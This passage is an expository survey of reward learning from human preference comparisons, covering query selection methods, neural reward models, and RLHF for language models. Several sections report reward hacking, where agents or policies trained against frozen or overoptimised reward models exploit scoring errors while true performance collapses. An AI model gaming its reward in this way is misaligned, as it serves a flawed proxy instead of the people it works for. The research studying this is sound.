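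In the flat town, every remaining candidate ranks the shortest route first, so not knowing which candidate is correct doesn't make the passenger's route worse. The same is true of some choices among hills. If a tunnel opens that takes 10 minutes and 15 units, it beats or equals both X and Y on each feature, so every candidate ranks it first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) defines the set of policies that could still be optimal given the remaining uncertainty about linear weights. Once that set contains a single policy, more answers can't improve the machine's behaviour in that environment.

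*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models. It proves matching upper and lower bounds on how far a trained model falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on how well the chosen comparisons identify the directions that matter for the model's final performance, and errors in other directions have little effect. The analysis is limited to directions that the available comparisons can identify, so the theorem doesn't cover what a wider set of texts would have shown.

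By the orthogonality argument, a new environment is safe if every feature difference between its trajectories is a linear combination of differences that people judged in training. Changes to the reward weights that are orthogonal to those judged differences then can't affect any choice there. A flat town on another continent meets this condition even if it looks nothing like the training town, while the training town stops meeting it if a road opens over a hill.

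The ambiguity can do little harm even after a failed test. Suppose the passenger has chosen X over Y, which leaves the candidates with a between roughly 0.6 and 1, and a new route opens that takes 12 minutes and 25 units. Candidates with a below about 0.71 prefer the new route, and the others prefer X. The program might now choose the wrong one of these two routes, but that would reduce the reward by at most 2. Before the passenger had answered any question about hills, a wrong choice between X and Y could have reduced it by 15.

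## Neural reward models since 2017: frozen and reused rewards

When a reward function is a weighted sum of a few features, a designer can work out exactly what the answers to the comparisons leave undetermined. Many reward functions since 2017 are instead neural networks, called reward models, that take in raw observations such as screen images rather than a short list of features and return a number. A reward model's output is hard to predict for images unlike those in its training comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used reward models to train agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks.

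### A reward model that trains alongside the policy

In their method, a person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls them equally good or impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. The clips come from the agent's recent behaviour. They almost never start in the same state, unlike the two drives in a query by Sadigh and colleagues. A person may therefore prefer a clip because it starts in a better situation rather than because the agent plays better, but the program can also learn from this that some situations are better than others.

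The program trains an ensemble of networks, each on its own random sample of the answers, then rescales their outputs and averages them to get the reward. To choose queries, it draws many pairs of recent clips and picks those on which the networks' predictions differ most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. The preference model is the logistic one, with an added 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

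The agent acts and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward, while the person compares clips of its behaviour and the networks train on all the answers so far. After 700 human answers per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, though it is unclear how to write a reward function for backflips by hand. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers.

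In this loop, the policy determines which clips people see, and their answers determine the reward that trains the policy. This process corrects some errors. If a reward model for driving overrates weaving between lanes, the car weaves more, clips of weaving appear in the queries, people reject them, and the predicted reward for weaving falls. The opposite error can last much longer. If the reward model underrates slowing down for cyclists, the car stops doing it, so it no longer appears in the clips and people can't say that it was better.

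Exploration can break this deadlock, but not always. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that agents made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play rarely reaches anything worth rewarding. Expert demonstrations helped greatly in both games, partly because they brought the agents to situations worth asking people to compare.

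### Stopping the questions

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, which test how much one part of a method matters by removing it. In one, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program with access to the true reward answered 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The reward models learned only part of the true reward, and the resulting behaviour could be bizarre. In Pong, a table tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

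Christiano and colleagues attributed the failure to the change in the states the agent visits as it learns. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so early clips probably contained many lost points and very few winning shots. The reward model could then learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. The rules of Pong never changed during training, so this failure came from the trajectories alone.

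A frozen reward model can fail even when its training data doesn't come only from a poor player. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run on each of nine Atari games, after up to 6,800 comparisons spread across training, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not score significantly higher in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it scored much lower in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

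The original agents could have found the same loopholes, but once an agent exploited one often, clips of it appeared among the queries and were marked down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score during joint training, but found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. These comparisons also came from a program with access to the score, so human mistakes can't explain the failures.

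### Training a new policy from scratch

That paper devoted about half a page to its experiment with frozen reward models. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made the problem their main subject in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips. After reward learning ends, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a new policy, the relearner, from scratch. They measure both policies by the true reward, which they know because they used it to simulate the answers with the logistic model.

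Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for forward speed and loses some for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, or 1 million to 8 million in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners per model.

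With more training, the samplers ran better but the relearners ran worse. Judging the reward models by their samplers would therefore have favored the ones least useful for training a new policy.

The comparisons may explain this. In an 8-million-step run, the sampler soon learned to run well, so most of the clips showed good running, while the clips from a 1-million-step run ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model in the longer run overfitted to good running and learned little about how to get from bad running to good. A relearner starts out moving badly, so it needs a reward function that distinguishes bad movement from slightly less bad movement. One way to test this hypothesis would be to add clips of poor running to the data from the longer runs.

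The HalfCheetah reward models may still have ranked good running highest and merely been hard to learn from. A second experiment rules out this explanation for its own setting, a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a two-cell gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The researchers calculated a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward directly, so a relearner could not fail merely because learning was difficult.

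When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When it was an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well in both cases, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference.

The samplers had mostly stayed in the inner room, so there were few clips of the outer one. A single network sometimes gave an unvisited cell a higher reward than anything in the data, and the relearner went there. Averaging the networks' rewards reduces such errors when the networks overrate different cells. Suppose the best cells are worth 10, and one network gives an outer cell 15 while the other four give it 0. The average is 3, so the relearner stays inside. Averaging adds no data about the outer room, though, and it would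 fail if all five networks overrated the same cell.

Training the sampler for longer does not always do harm. On a smaller grid with a single rewarding cell, relearners did slightly better than their samplers however long the samplers had trained. Even there, the learned reward function began to move away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, as measured by a distance that ignores scale and potential shaping. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that they don't know whether the Atari failures have the same cause.

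### Learned reward or training aid

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward function works only for the policy that trained with it, the method hasn't really learned a reward function. At most, it is a way of learning a policy from preferences, with a reward function as an aid. A reward function that captures what a person wants should be usable for training a different policy later, perhaps with a better algorithm or a larger network.

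How joint training works supports this view. A sampler learns from a series of changing reward functions, each of which only has to be good enough near the policy's behaviour at the time. A robot may learn to stand up from the first and to run faster from a later one, and the sampler keeps both skills. A relearner has to learn everything from the last reward function, which may no longer give much guidance on standing up.

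Many developers need only one good policy, so they can keep the policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept that this may be fine if the policy only has to work passably in its training environment. For that purpose, the Atari results support continuing to ask people for comparisons during training. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it an advantage of the method that people can refine the reward function as the agent's situations change.

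Continued questioning requires people to keep answering for as long as the policy or its surroundings keep changing. They can usually correct a mistake only after the policy has started to make it, which does little harm in a video game but could do serious harm in a real car. Continuing to ask also just postpones the questions about a new environment, such as the hilly town.

Retraining is a useful test, but the relearner trains in the same environment, so the test is easier than the transfer to new environments that concerned Sadigh and colleagues. The flat-town reward function from the previous section would pass, even though a car using it could choose the wrong road over a hill. A reward function that fails a retraining test is a poor candidate for reuse anywhere, but passing is only weak evidence that it will work in other environments.

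### Prompts as environments, replies as trajectories

Language model training has the same structure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers, then collect comparisons between its replies and train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward of the replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

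The prompt corresponds to the environment, or more exactly to the scenario, and the reply to the trajectory. Both replies in a comparison usually answer the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the two parts of the data. Let x be a prompt and y a reply. The pairs on which the reward model trains, and those on which the policy later uses it, have the probabilities

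training: ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y | x)

use: ρ(x) · π_θ(y | x).

Here ρ_label is the distribution of prompts in the comparisons and ρ is the distribution in later use, while π_ref is the original model and π_θ is the current one. The reward model's inputs can differ from the data it was trained on because the prompts have changed, the policy has changed, or both. The policy always changes, because the training is meant to change it.

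*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that even unlimited comparisons of the original model's replies may not solve this. A reward model usually can't match human judgement on every reply, so training finds the best compromise for the replies in the data. A later policy writes different replies, for which another compromise would be better. The fog example has the same problem, with kinds of weather in place of kinds of reply.

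Their remedy reweights the old comparisons, so it needs no new ones. Each comparison's weight is the probability that the current policy would write those two replies, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the current policy is twice as likely as the original model to write each reply, the comparison counts four times as much. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries judged better than a reference rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. A larger reward model judged the summaries in place of people.

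The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. To keep the estimates stable, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of a million into 1.014. They also change the penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original model. In an ablation with a single run per method, most of the gain came with this second change: the standard method won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, the new penalty with the old reward model won 67.5 per cent, and the full method won 71.7 per cent.

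### Fresh comparisons against fixed ones

The more direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the new replies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this over four rounds with a small language model. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's replies to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. A much larger reward model was again used in place of a human judge.

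After the first round, the policy's true score collapsed once training had moved it far enough from the original model. By the fourth round it no longer collapsed, even when the reward model was trained only on that round's comparisons. Each round collected the same amount of data, so more data alone can't explain the improvement. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap between predicted and true reward remained after the fourth.

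The new policy's starting point may explain why this result differs from the HalfCheetah results, where comparisons from a well-trained policy made a poor reward function for a new one. The most reliable procedure in Wolf and colleagues' experiments restarted each round from the original language model, which could already write competent replies, whereas a HalfCheetah relearner starts with random movements. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier reward hacking, even with a better reward model. The explanation for the HalfCheetah results is also consistent with pooling being better, since the pooled data include both early and late behaviour.

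A larger experiment in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) supports this, using a nine-billion-parameter model from Google and up to 200,000 prompts. The fixed-data method collected every comparison on replies from the original model. A similar method that switched to replies from the latest policy after every 25,600 comparisons did much better. The best method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and also chose which replies to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the fixed-data method's performance with 200,000.

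The tenfold saving therefore comes from both fresher replies and better-chosen questions. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Fresh comparisons didn't guarantee stable training, as earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

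Collecting fresh comparisons also has the limit described earlier for driving. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, says that fresh comparisons expose ranking errors that fixed ones can hide, but that they depend on what the current model writes.

### New prompts and borrowed reward models

Asghari and colleagues tested their models on new prompts, but drew them from the same collection as the training prompts and used the same simulated judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing reward models on unfamiliar prompts. About 70 per cent of its prompts come from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

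Much of the drop could come from the change in format rather than from the new prompts. In the original test, a reward model had to pick the better of two replies, while in the new one it mostly has to pick the best of four. If a model ranks the right reply above any given wrong one 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the right reply above all three wrong ones only 73 per cent of the time.

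In the same paper, Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same eight-billion-parameter language model. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the language model they were training. Results dropped significantly when a reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts than the one used in reinforcement learning. That collection also had different replies and judgements, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the prompts themselves. Results dropped most when the reward model had been built from a different base model than the language model, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark.

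Benchmark scores were much more predictive when the policy stayed fixed. In another test, a language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt and a reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87. Sixteen ordinary replies are unlikely to include those the reward model misjudges most, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards producing them. A year earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

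Developers have partly adapted to this. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they usually repeat the standard procedure, updating the comparisons and reward models as they go. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for replies that score unusually well but do badly on independent checks, and testing the trained policy with something other than the reward model used to train it. Malik and colleagues advise developers who like a high-scoring reward model to train their own with the same recipe rather than reuse the finished model.

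## Better questions since 2018

Volume removal favours the question whose answer the program can predict least well. Researchers have since found better ways to choose questions and have tried reward functions more flexible than a weighted sum. Most of this work speeds up learning in the environment where people answer the questions, but only some of it makes the learned reward more reliable in other environments.

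### Two identical drives

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proved that under volume removal no question scores higher than one with two identical trajectories. If A and B are the same, the feature difference φ is zero, and the logistic model gives

P(A chosen over B | w) = 1/[1 + exp(0)] = 1/2

for every list of weights w. Either answer therefore removes half of the volume, which is the maximum score. But the answer halves the probability of every candidate equally. Once the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, they are exactly what they were before the question.

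The method works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck at a local maximum before it finds such a pair. The question it finds instead can be nearly as bad. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where the preferred speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking someone to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second splits the candidate speeds in half, but nobody could see the difference.

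### Questions that people can answer

Their remedy is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. H(answer) is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. H(answer | w) measures how unsure a person with weights w would be, and E averages this over the program's current distribution. The best questions are therefore those the person can answer easily but whose answers are hard to predict. The difference between H(answer) and E[H(answer | w)] also equals the expected fall in the program's uncertainty about w.

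Take the four equally likely passengers from the example of the 2017 method, with weights on drifts and hard brakes of (−0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, −0.8), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Volume removal can't separate these three questions:

| Trajectory A compared with B | Volume removal score | H(answer) | Average H(answer given w) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one fewer drift, one more hard brake | 0.50 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
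| three fewer drifts, three more hard brakes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

In the last row, a passenger who minds only drifting chooses A 95 per cent of the time, and one who minds only hard braking chooses B just as often. The program can't predict which the passenger will choose, but it will learn a lot from the choice.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on 100 simulated users in each of four environments, including the driving simulator and a robot arm. The weights were learned faster with information gain in all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially early on. An "about equal" option improved both methods. In the user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain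 questions easier (p < 0.005), while volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't tell apart. In driving and throwing, they also preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so people who haven't done this might answer less reliably.

The final behaviour took place in the same environments as the questions. Choosing questions by information gain should help somewhat in new environments, because it favours questions with large feature differences, which determine the weights more precisely. But it can't help with features that never vary.

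The paper's stopping rule can make the learning look complete when it isn't. The designer sets a threshold for each question, and the program stops when no question is expected to reveal more information than its threshold. In the flat town from the route example, the program would soon know the sum of the weights on minutes and energy. Further questions would then reveal almost nothing, so the rule would end the session even though the program still couldn't choose a route where there are hills.

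Bıyık and colleagues also claimed that greedy selection by information gain has the same kind of guarantee as volume removal. Their proof relies on diminishing returns for a fixed set of questions, but the program picks each question after seeing earlier answers. A surprising answer can make the program less certain, which makes other questions more valuable. According to later work cited by Ellis and colleagues, this method has no known guarantee, so the case for it is mainly experimental.

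### Ten questions at a time

Biyik and colleagues found that building questions one at a time took an average of 36 seconds per question for driving and 146 for a simulated swimming robot. Their batch method took about 3 seconds per question by choosing ten at once from a ready-made pool of 500,000. It needs more questions in total because the program can't use the answer to one question when choosing the others in the batch.

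Taking the ten highest-scoring questions would produce ten near-copies. In 2018, when they still used volume removal, Bıyık and Sadigh therefore tried several ways to vary the questions in a batch. The most successful method starts with the 200 best questions, finds the two with the most similar feature differences, and drops the less informative one, repeating this until ten remain. Their guarantee is weak because it allows for nine of the ten questions being useless, and so for ten times as many questions as the one-at-a-time method.

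The 2024 version uses information gain and a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets, to choose each batch of questions. For two equally informative questions with similarity s, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s², so it is zero for identical questions and highest for unrelated ones. This method learned faster than the other batch methods in four of five environments.

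Variety should help with transfer, because a new environment is safe if its feature differences are combinations of ones that people have judged. Similarly, Biyik and colleagues say that a program can learn the true reward from poor trajectories alone if the questions cover the feature space well. But they created their pool by taking random actions from one fixed starting state. The program could only choose varied questions from that pool, whereas in 2017 it had designed the traffic situation itself.

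### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues reduced the number of questions by asking for a demonstration first. Their method, DemPref, replaces the uniform prior with one that favours weights consistent with the demonstration. With one demonstration and 10 questions, it matched what the older method learned from about 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving a robot arm. For the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

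The DemPref user study is one of the few that changed the environment between training and testing. Fifteen people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers then changed the layout and showed participants how the robot behaved. Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task (p = 0.02). The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal at all. In one test layout, the obstacle was closer than before, and the learned reward put so much weight on avoiding it that the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for approaching the goal.

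This is encouraging for comparisons, but the study didn't include a robot trained on comparisons alone, and Palan and colleagues leave a rigorous test of robustness to future work. The demonstration may also introduce its own dependence on the environment. As printed, their formula multiplies the prior by exp(β w·Φ), where Φ is the demonstration's feature totals and β reflects how well the person demonstrates. It omits a denominator that sums the same expression over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. If a pedestrian steps out and every possible drive includes a hard brake, the denominator would cancel the brake's effect, but without it the program treats the brake as evidence that the passenger likes braking. Later answers might never correct such an error, because a prior matters most where the questions provide no information.

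### Asking where a mistake would be costly

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, objected that choosing questions by information gain uses up questions on differences between weights that don't change behaviour. They drew 3,000 random lists of weights for the driving simulator. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different lists produced nearly the same path.

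Their method takes two plausible lists of weights, finds the best path under each, and asks the person to choose between the paths. It looks for the pair where a wrong choice would be worst. Cost here is the return with its sign reversed, and the regret of a path is its cost divided by the lowest possible cost under the same weights. In the hilly town, for the passenger who minds energy, route X has a cost of 26 and route Y has a cost of 16, so the regret of X is 1.63. For the passenger who minds time, Y has a cost of 19 and X has a cost of 14, so the regret of Y is 1.36. For each pair, the program adds the two regrets and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both lists of weights. It then asks about the pair with the highest result.

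In simulations, this method learned good paths with fewer questions than the alternatives, and the questions were easier because the two paths differed clearly in cost. But its usefulness in a new environment depends on where the program calculates the regret. In the flat town, both passengers take the shortest trip, so both ratios are 1 and no mistake seems possible. Regret calculated there would favor questions about minutes versus energy even less than information gain does. If the program calculated regret on the hilly roads instead, X against Y would rank as an important question.

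Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) draw the same distinction in *APReL*, a software library that implements these methods. They describe regret-based selection as a way to find the best trajectory rather than the underlying reward function. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar division for learning from demonstrations, with one selection rule for learning the reward and another for getting a good policy. The rule for policies has a proven bound on regret, though the tests so far cover only small grid worlds.

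### Agreement on behaviour

Ellis and colleagues let the designer say what the reward function has to get right, and where. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how closely two reward functions agree. It could measure, for example, whether they rank a sample of trajectories from the new environment in the same way. The program then looks for the question after which the remaining candidates should agree most. In full, it maximises

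Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

where w and w′ are independent draws from the current distribution. A pair of candidates counts heavily only if both would probably have given the answer q. The program doesn't need to know the true reward, because it treats each candidate in turn as if it were the true one.

Suppose a passenger may or may not mind hills, and may or may not mind toll roads, with all four combinations equally likely. The car will work in a new town with hills but no tolls. The passenger would answer a question about tolls correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one about hills 90 per cent. The toll question has the higher information gain, at 0.71 bits against 0.53. Let f be 1 if two candidates choose the same route in the new town and 0 otherwise. After the toll question, two randomly drawn candidates agree only half the time. After the hill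 question, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the program asks about hills.

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. One checks whether each of two reward functions predicts the answers that the other implies for a set of questions. Another compares the probabilities that the two reward functions assign to a list of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of w.

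They ran three transfer tests, all with simulated people. The program always asked its questions in one domain, and the researchers measured the learned reward in another:

- In a synthetic test with 15 features, the training values followed a bell curve. In the new domain, ten of the features were almost always close to −1 or +1.
- In a feeding task, the program learned where a patient wanted the spoon. It asked about one model of robot arm and used the reward on another.
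- In a language task, it learned a view of good writing from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and applied it to a philosophy forum. The features included readability and sentiment scores.

The new method beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85 per cent. This is good evidence that considering where a reward function will be used leads to better questions.

However, these tests are easier than many real changes of environment. In the synthetic test, the ten altered features keep nearly the same average and variance, and they remain independent of one another. The test has no case like the flat town, where two features always move together in training and then separate. In the writing test, the simulated person applies the same randomly drawn weights on both forums, and the program knows all the relevant features. Real readers may want different things from veterinary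 advice and philosophy.

The method also needs a representative sample from the new environment. If that sample has no hills, nothing leads the program to ask about them, and if the car later moves to a third town, it may lack answers that information gain would have collected. Even with a perfect sample, the questions have to come from the training domain. *CRED* (2026) instead keeps information gain but also chooses the environments.

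### Rewards that aren't a weighted sum

Better questions can't fix a reward function of the wrong form. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. This model treats the reward of every trajectory as uncertain and assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Apart from a correction that sets the reward at one reference point to zero, the link between trajectories with features Φ and Φ′ has the strength

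k(Φ, Φ′) = exp(−θ |Φ − Φ′|²),

where θ sets how quickly it fades with distance. After each answer, the program updates its estimates and chooses the next question by information gain.

Ten people tested the Gaussian process method by teaching a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores. The robot didn't know where the targets were and learned a reward based only on the speed and angle of its shot. A weighted sum of speed and angle can reward shots for being harder or further left, but it can't score a moderate speed or angle highest, so its best shot is always at the edge of the robot's range. After 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74 per cent of answers to new random questions, against 62 per cent for the weighted sum. On a nine-point scale, people rated the Gaussian process's final shot 6.9 on average and the weighted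 sum's 3.4. A Gaussian process trained on random questions scored 5.1, so the choice of questions mattered as well.

This flexibility makes it harder to generalize to new environments. With θ = 1, the strength of the link is 0.37 for two trajectories one unit apart, but only about 0.0001 at three units, so an answer about one shot provides almost no information about a very different one. A weighted sum applies the same learned weights everywhere, which is useful if the form is right and misleading if it isn't. In the route example, a single question about the hill greatly narrowed the plausible weights. With a Gaussian process, the rewards of all hilly routes are uncertain, and one answer reduces that uncertainty mainly for routes similar to X and Y. Because the model assigns high uncertainty to the other hilly routes, a cautious planner could avoid them or ask more questions.

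The choice of test trajectories also affected which method looked best. Random actions in the driving simulator mostly make the car shuffle slightly forwards and backwards, so Bıyık and colleagues used a varied set of test trajectories, spaced apart by their features. They warn that too large a test set would consist mostly of this uninteresting driving, and that random questions could then seem as good as chosen ones or better, because the training pool is full of the same driving. A method can therefore score well on a test set drawn like the training data by learning common behaviour well, even if it learns rare behaviour badly.

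### Features learned from the answers

A Gaussian process still needs someone to supply the features, and it becomes slow when there are many of them. Katz and colleagues kept a weighted sum of four hand-written driving features but added a fifth, computed by a small neural network trained on each person's answers. Predictions improved for 14 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The gains were small mainly where the hand-written features already predicted well.

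Katz and colleagues had to stop using information gain to choose the questions. One question chosen that way asked people to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. The answer would show how a person weighs collisions against leaving the road, but little about ordinary driving. The researchers instead picked two likely but clearly different lists of weights and showed the best drive under each. These drives look more realistic, but using them means that people never judge many of the bad trajectories that an optimiser might later exploit.

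The network's inputs limited the feature it could learn. It received the distance to the other car but not the direction, so it gave the same value to being ahead or behind. When the researchers added an input showing whether the gap was growing or shrinking, one driver's network showed a preference for being in front. The original network could not have learned this preference from any number of extra answers.

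Every question used the same traffic scenario, in which the other car moved from the right lane to the middle one. That driver's network gave its highest values to positions just left of the other car, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic. This preference could also be a habit suited to this particular lane change, and only a different scenario could separate the two explanations. The network had about 600 adjustable numbers and learned from 70 answers, with 30 more used to choose among trained versions. The program selected the questions using only the hand-written features, so they were not chosen to test what the network had learned.

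*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses this last problem for rewards that are entirely neural networks. The program first trains a network on a small set of answers and records how its parameters change. It finds the few directions that account for most of the change and keeps a probability distribution only over changes in those directions. After each new answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, and uses the result to choose the next question from a pool. Tracking a few directions instead of all the parameters makes active questioning practical for large networks. But the initial answers determine those directions, so if those answers all come from similar situations, the program may be unable to represent its uncertainty about different ones and so have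 no basis for choosing questions about them.

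## Choosing the environments as well as the trajectories

A program that chooses only which questions to ask can't learn about hills in a flat town. It could learn more if it also chose the environment. Researchers first developed this idea mostly for other kinds of human input, such as demonstrations and engineer-written reward functions, and applied it more fully to trajectory comparisons in 2025.

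### A stated reward as evidence

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a flight-booking assistant to show what a designer can miss when tuning a reward function by trial and error. The designer, Alice, wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). She starts with a penalty on price alone, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and it switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She stops there, forgetting about red-eyes because the omission hasn't caused a mistake yet. The next time, the assistant buys a cheap red-eye that she would have paid to avoid.

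To work through the example, suppose Alice tested the assistant on three flights:

| Flight | Layover | Red-eye | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | no | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | yes | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Her reward function leads to the $7 flight, so that flight is presumably the best of the three. If her true red-eye penalty is r dollars and the $5 for a layover is taken as known, the three costs are 11 + r, 7 + r and 13. The $7 flight is therefore best whenever r is below 6. Her reward function sets r to zero, but it is equally good evidence for any penalty from zero to just under $6.

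This way of reading a reward function comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the weights a designer writes down, w̃, as evidence about the true weights w, and only in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(w̃ | w, training environment) ∝ exp(β w·Φ̃).

Here Φ̃ is the average of the feature totals for the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing a reward function. If two candidate reward functions would score all behaviour in that environment identically, the program treats them as equally likely, even if the designer wrote down one of them.

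The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot whose designer has tested it on a map of dirt and grass. The robot is then used on a map that also contains lava, which the designer never thought to penalise. A robot that simply optimises the stated reward drives straight through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it plans for the worst plausible weight and goes around. This resembles the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues and has the same drawback, since the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method did less well when a classifier first labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

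Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* adds such questions. The program offers Alice a small set of reward functions, selected by information gain, and she picks the one whose resulting behaviour she likes best. One option might penalise only price, which leads to the $6 flight. Another might add a penalty of 3 for red-eyes but ignore layovers, which leads to the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight but prefers the second, so 13 is less than 11 + r, and r is above 2.

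In simulations with 20 features, small random sets of reward functions led to better choices in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. Actively chosen sets did better still. In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features. A program that modeled the reward as a weighted sum ended up with very little uncertainty about its answer but had high regret in the test environments.

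Every question was still about a single training environment. If none of the available flights were red-eyes, no choice of reward functions could reveal what Alice thinks of red-eyes. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose designing the environments as future work. They cite *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses several tasks to resolve ambiguities that a single task leaves.

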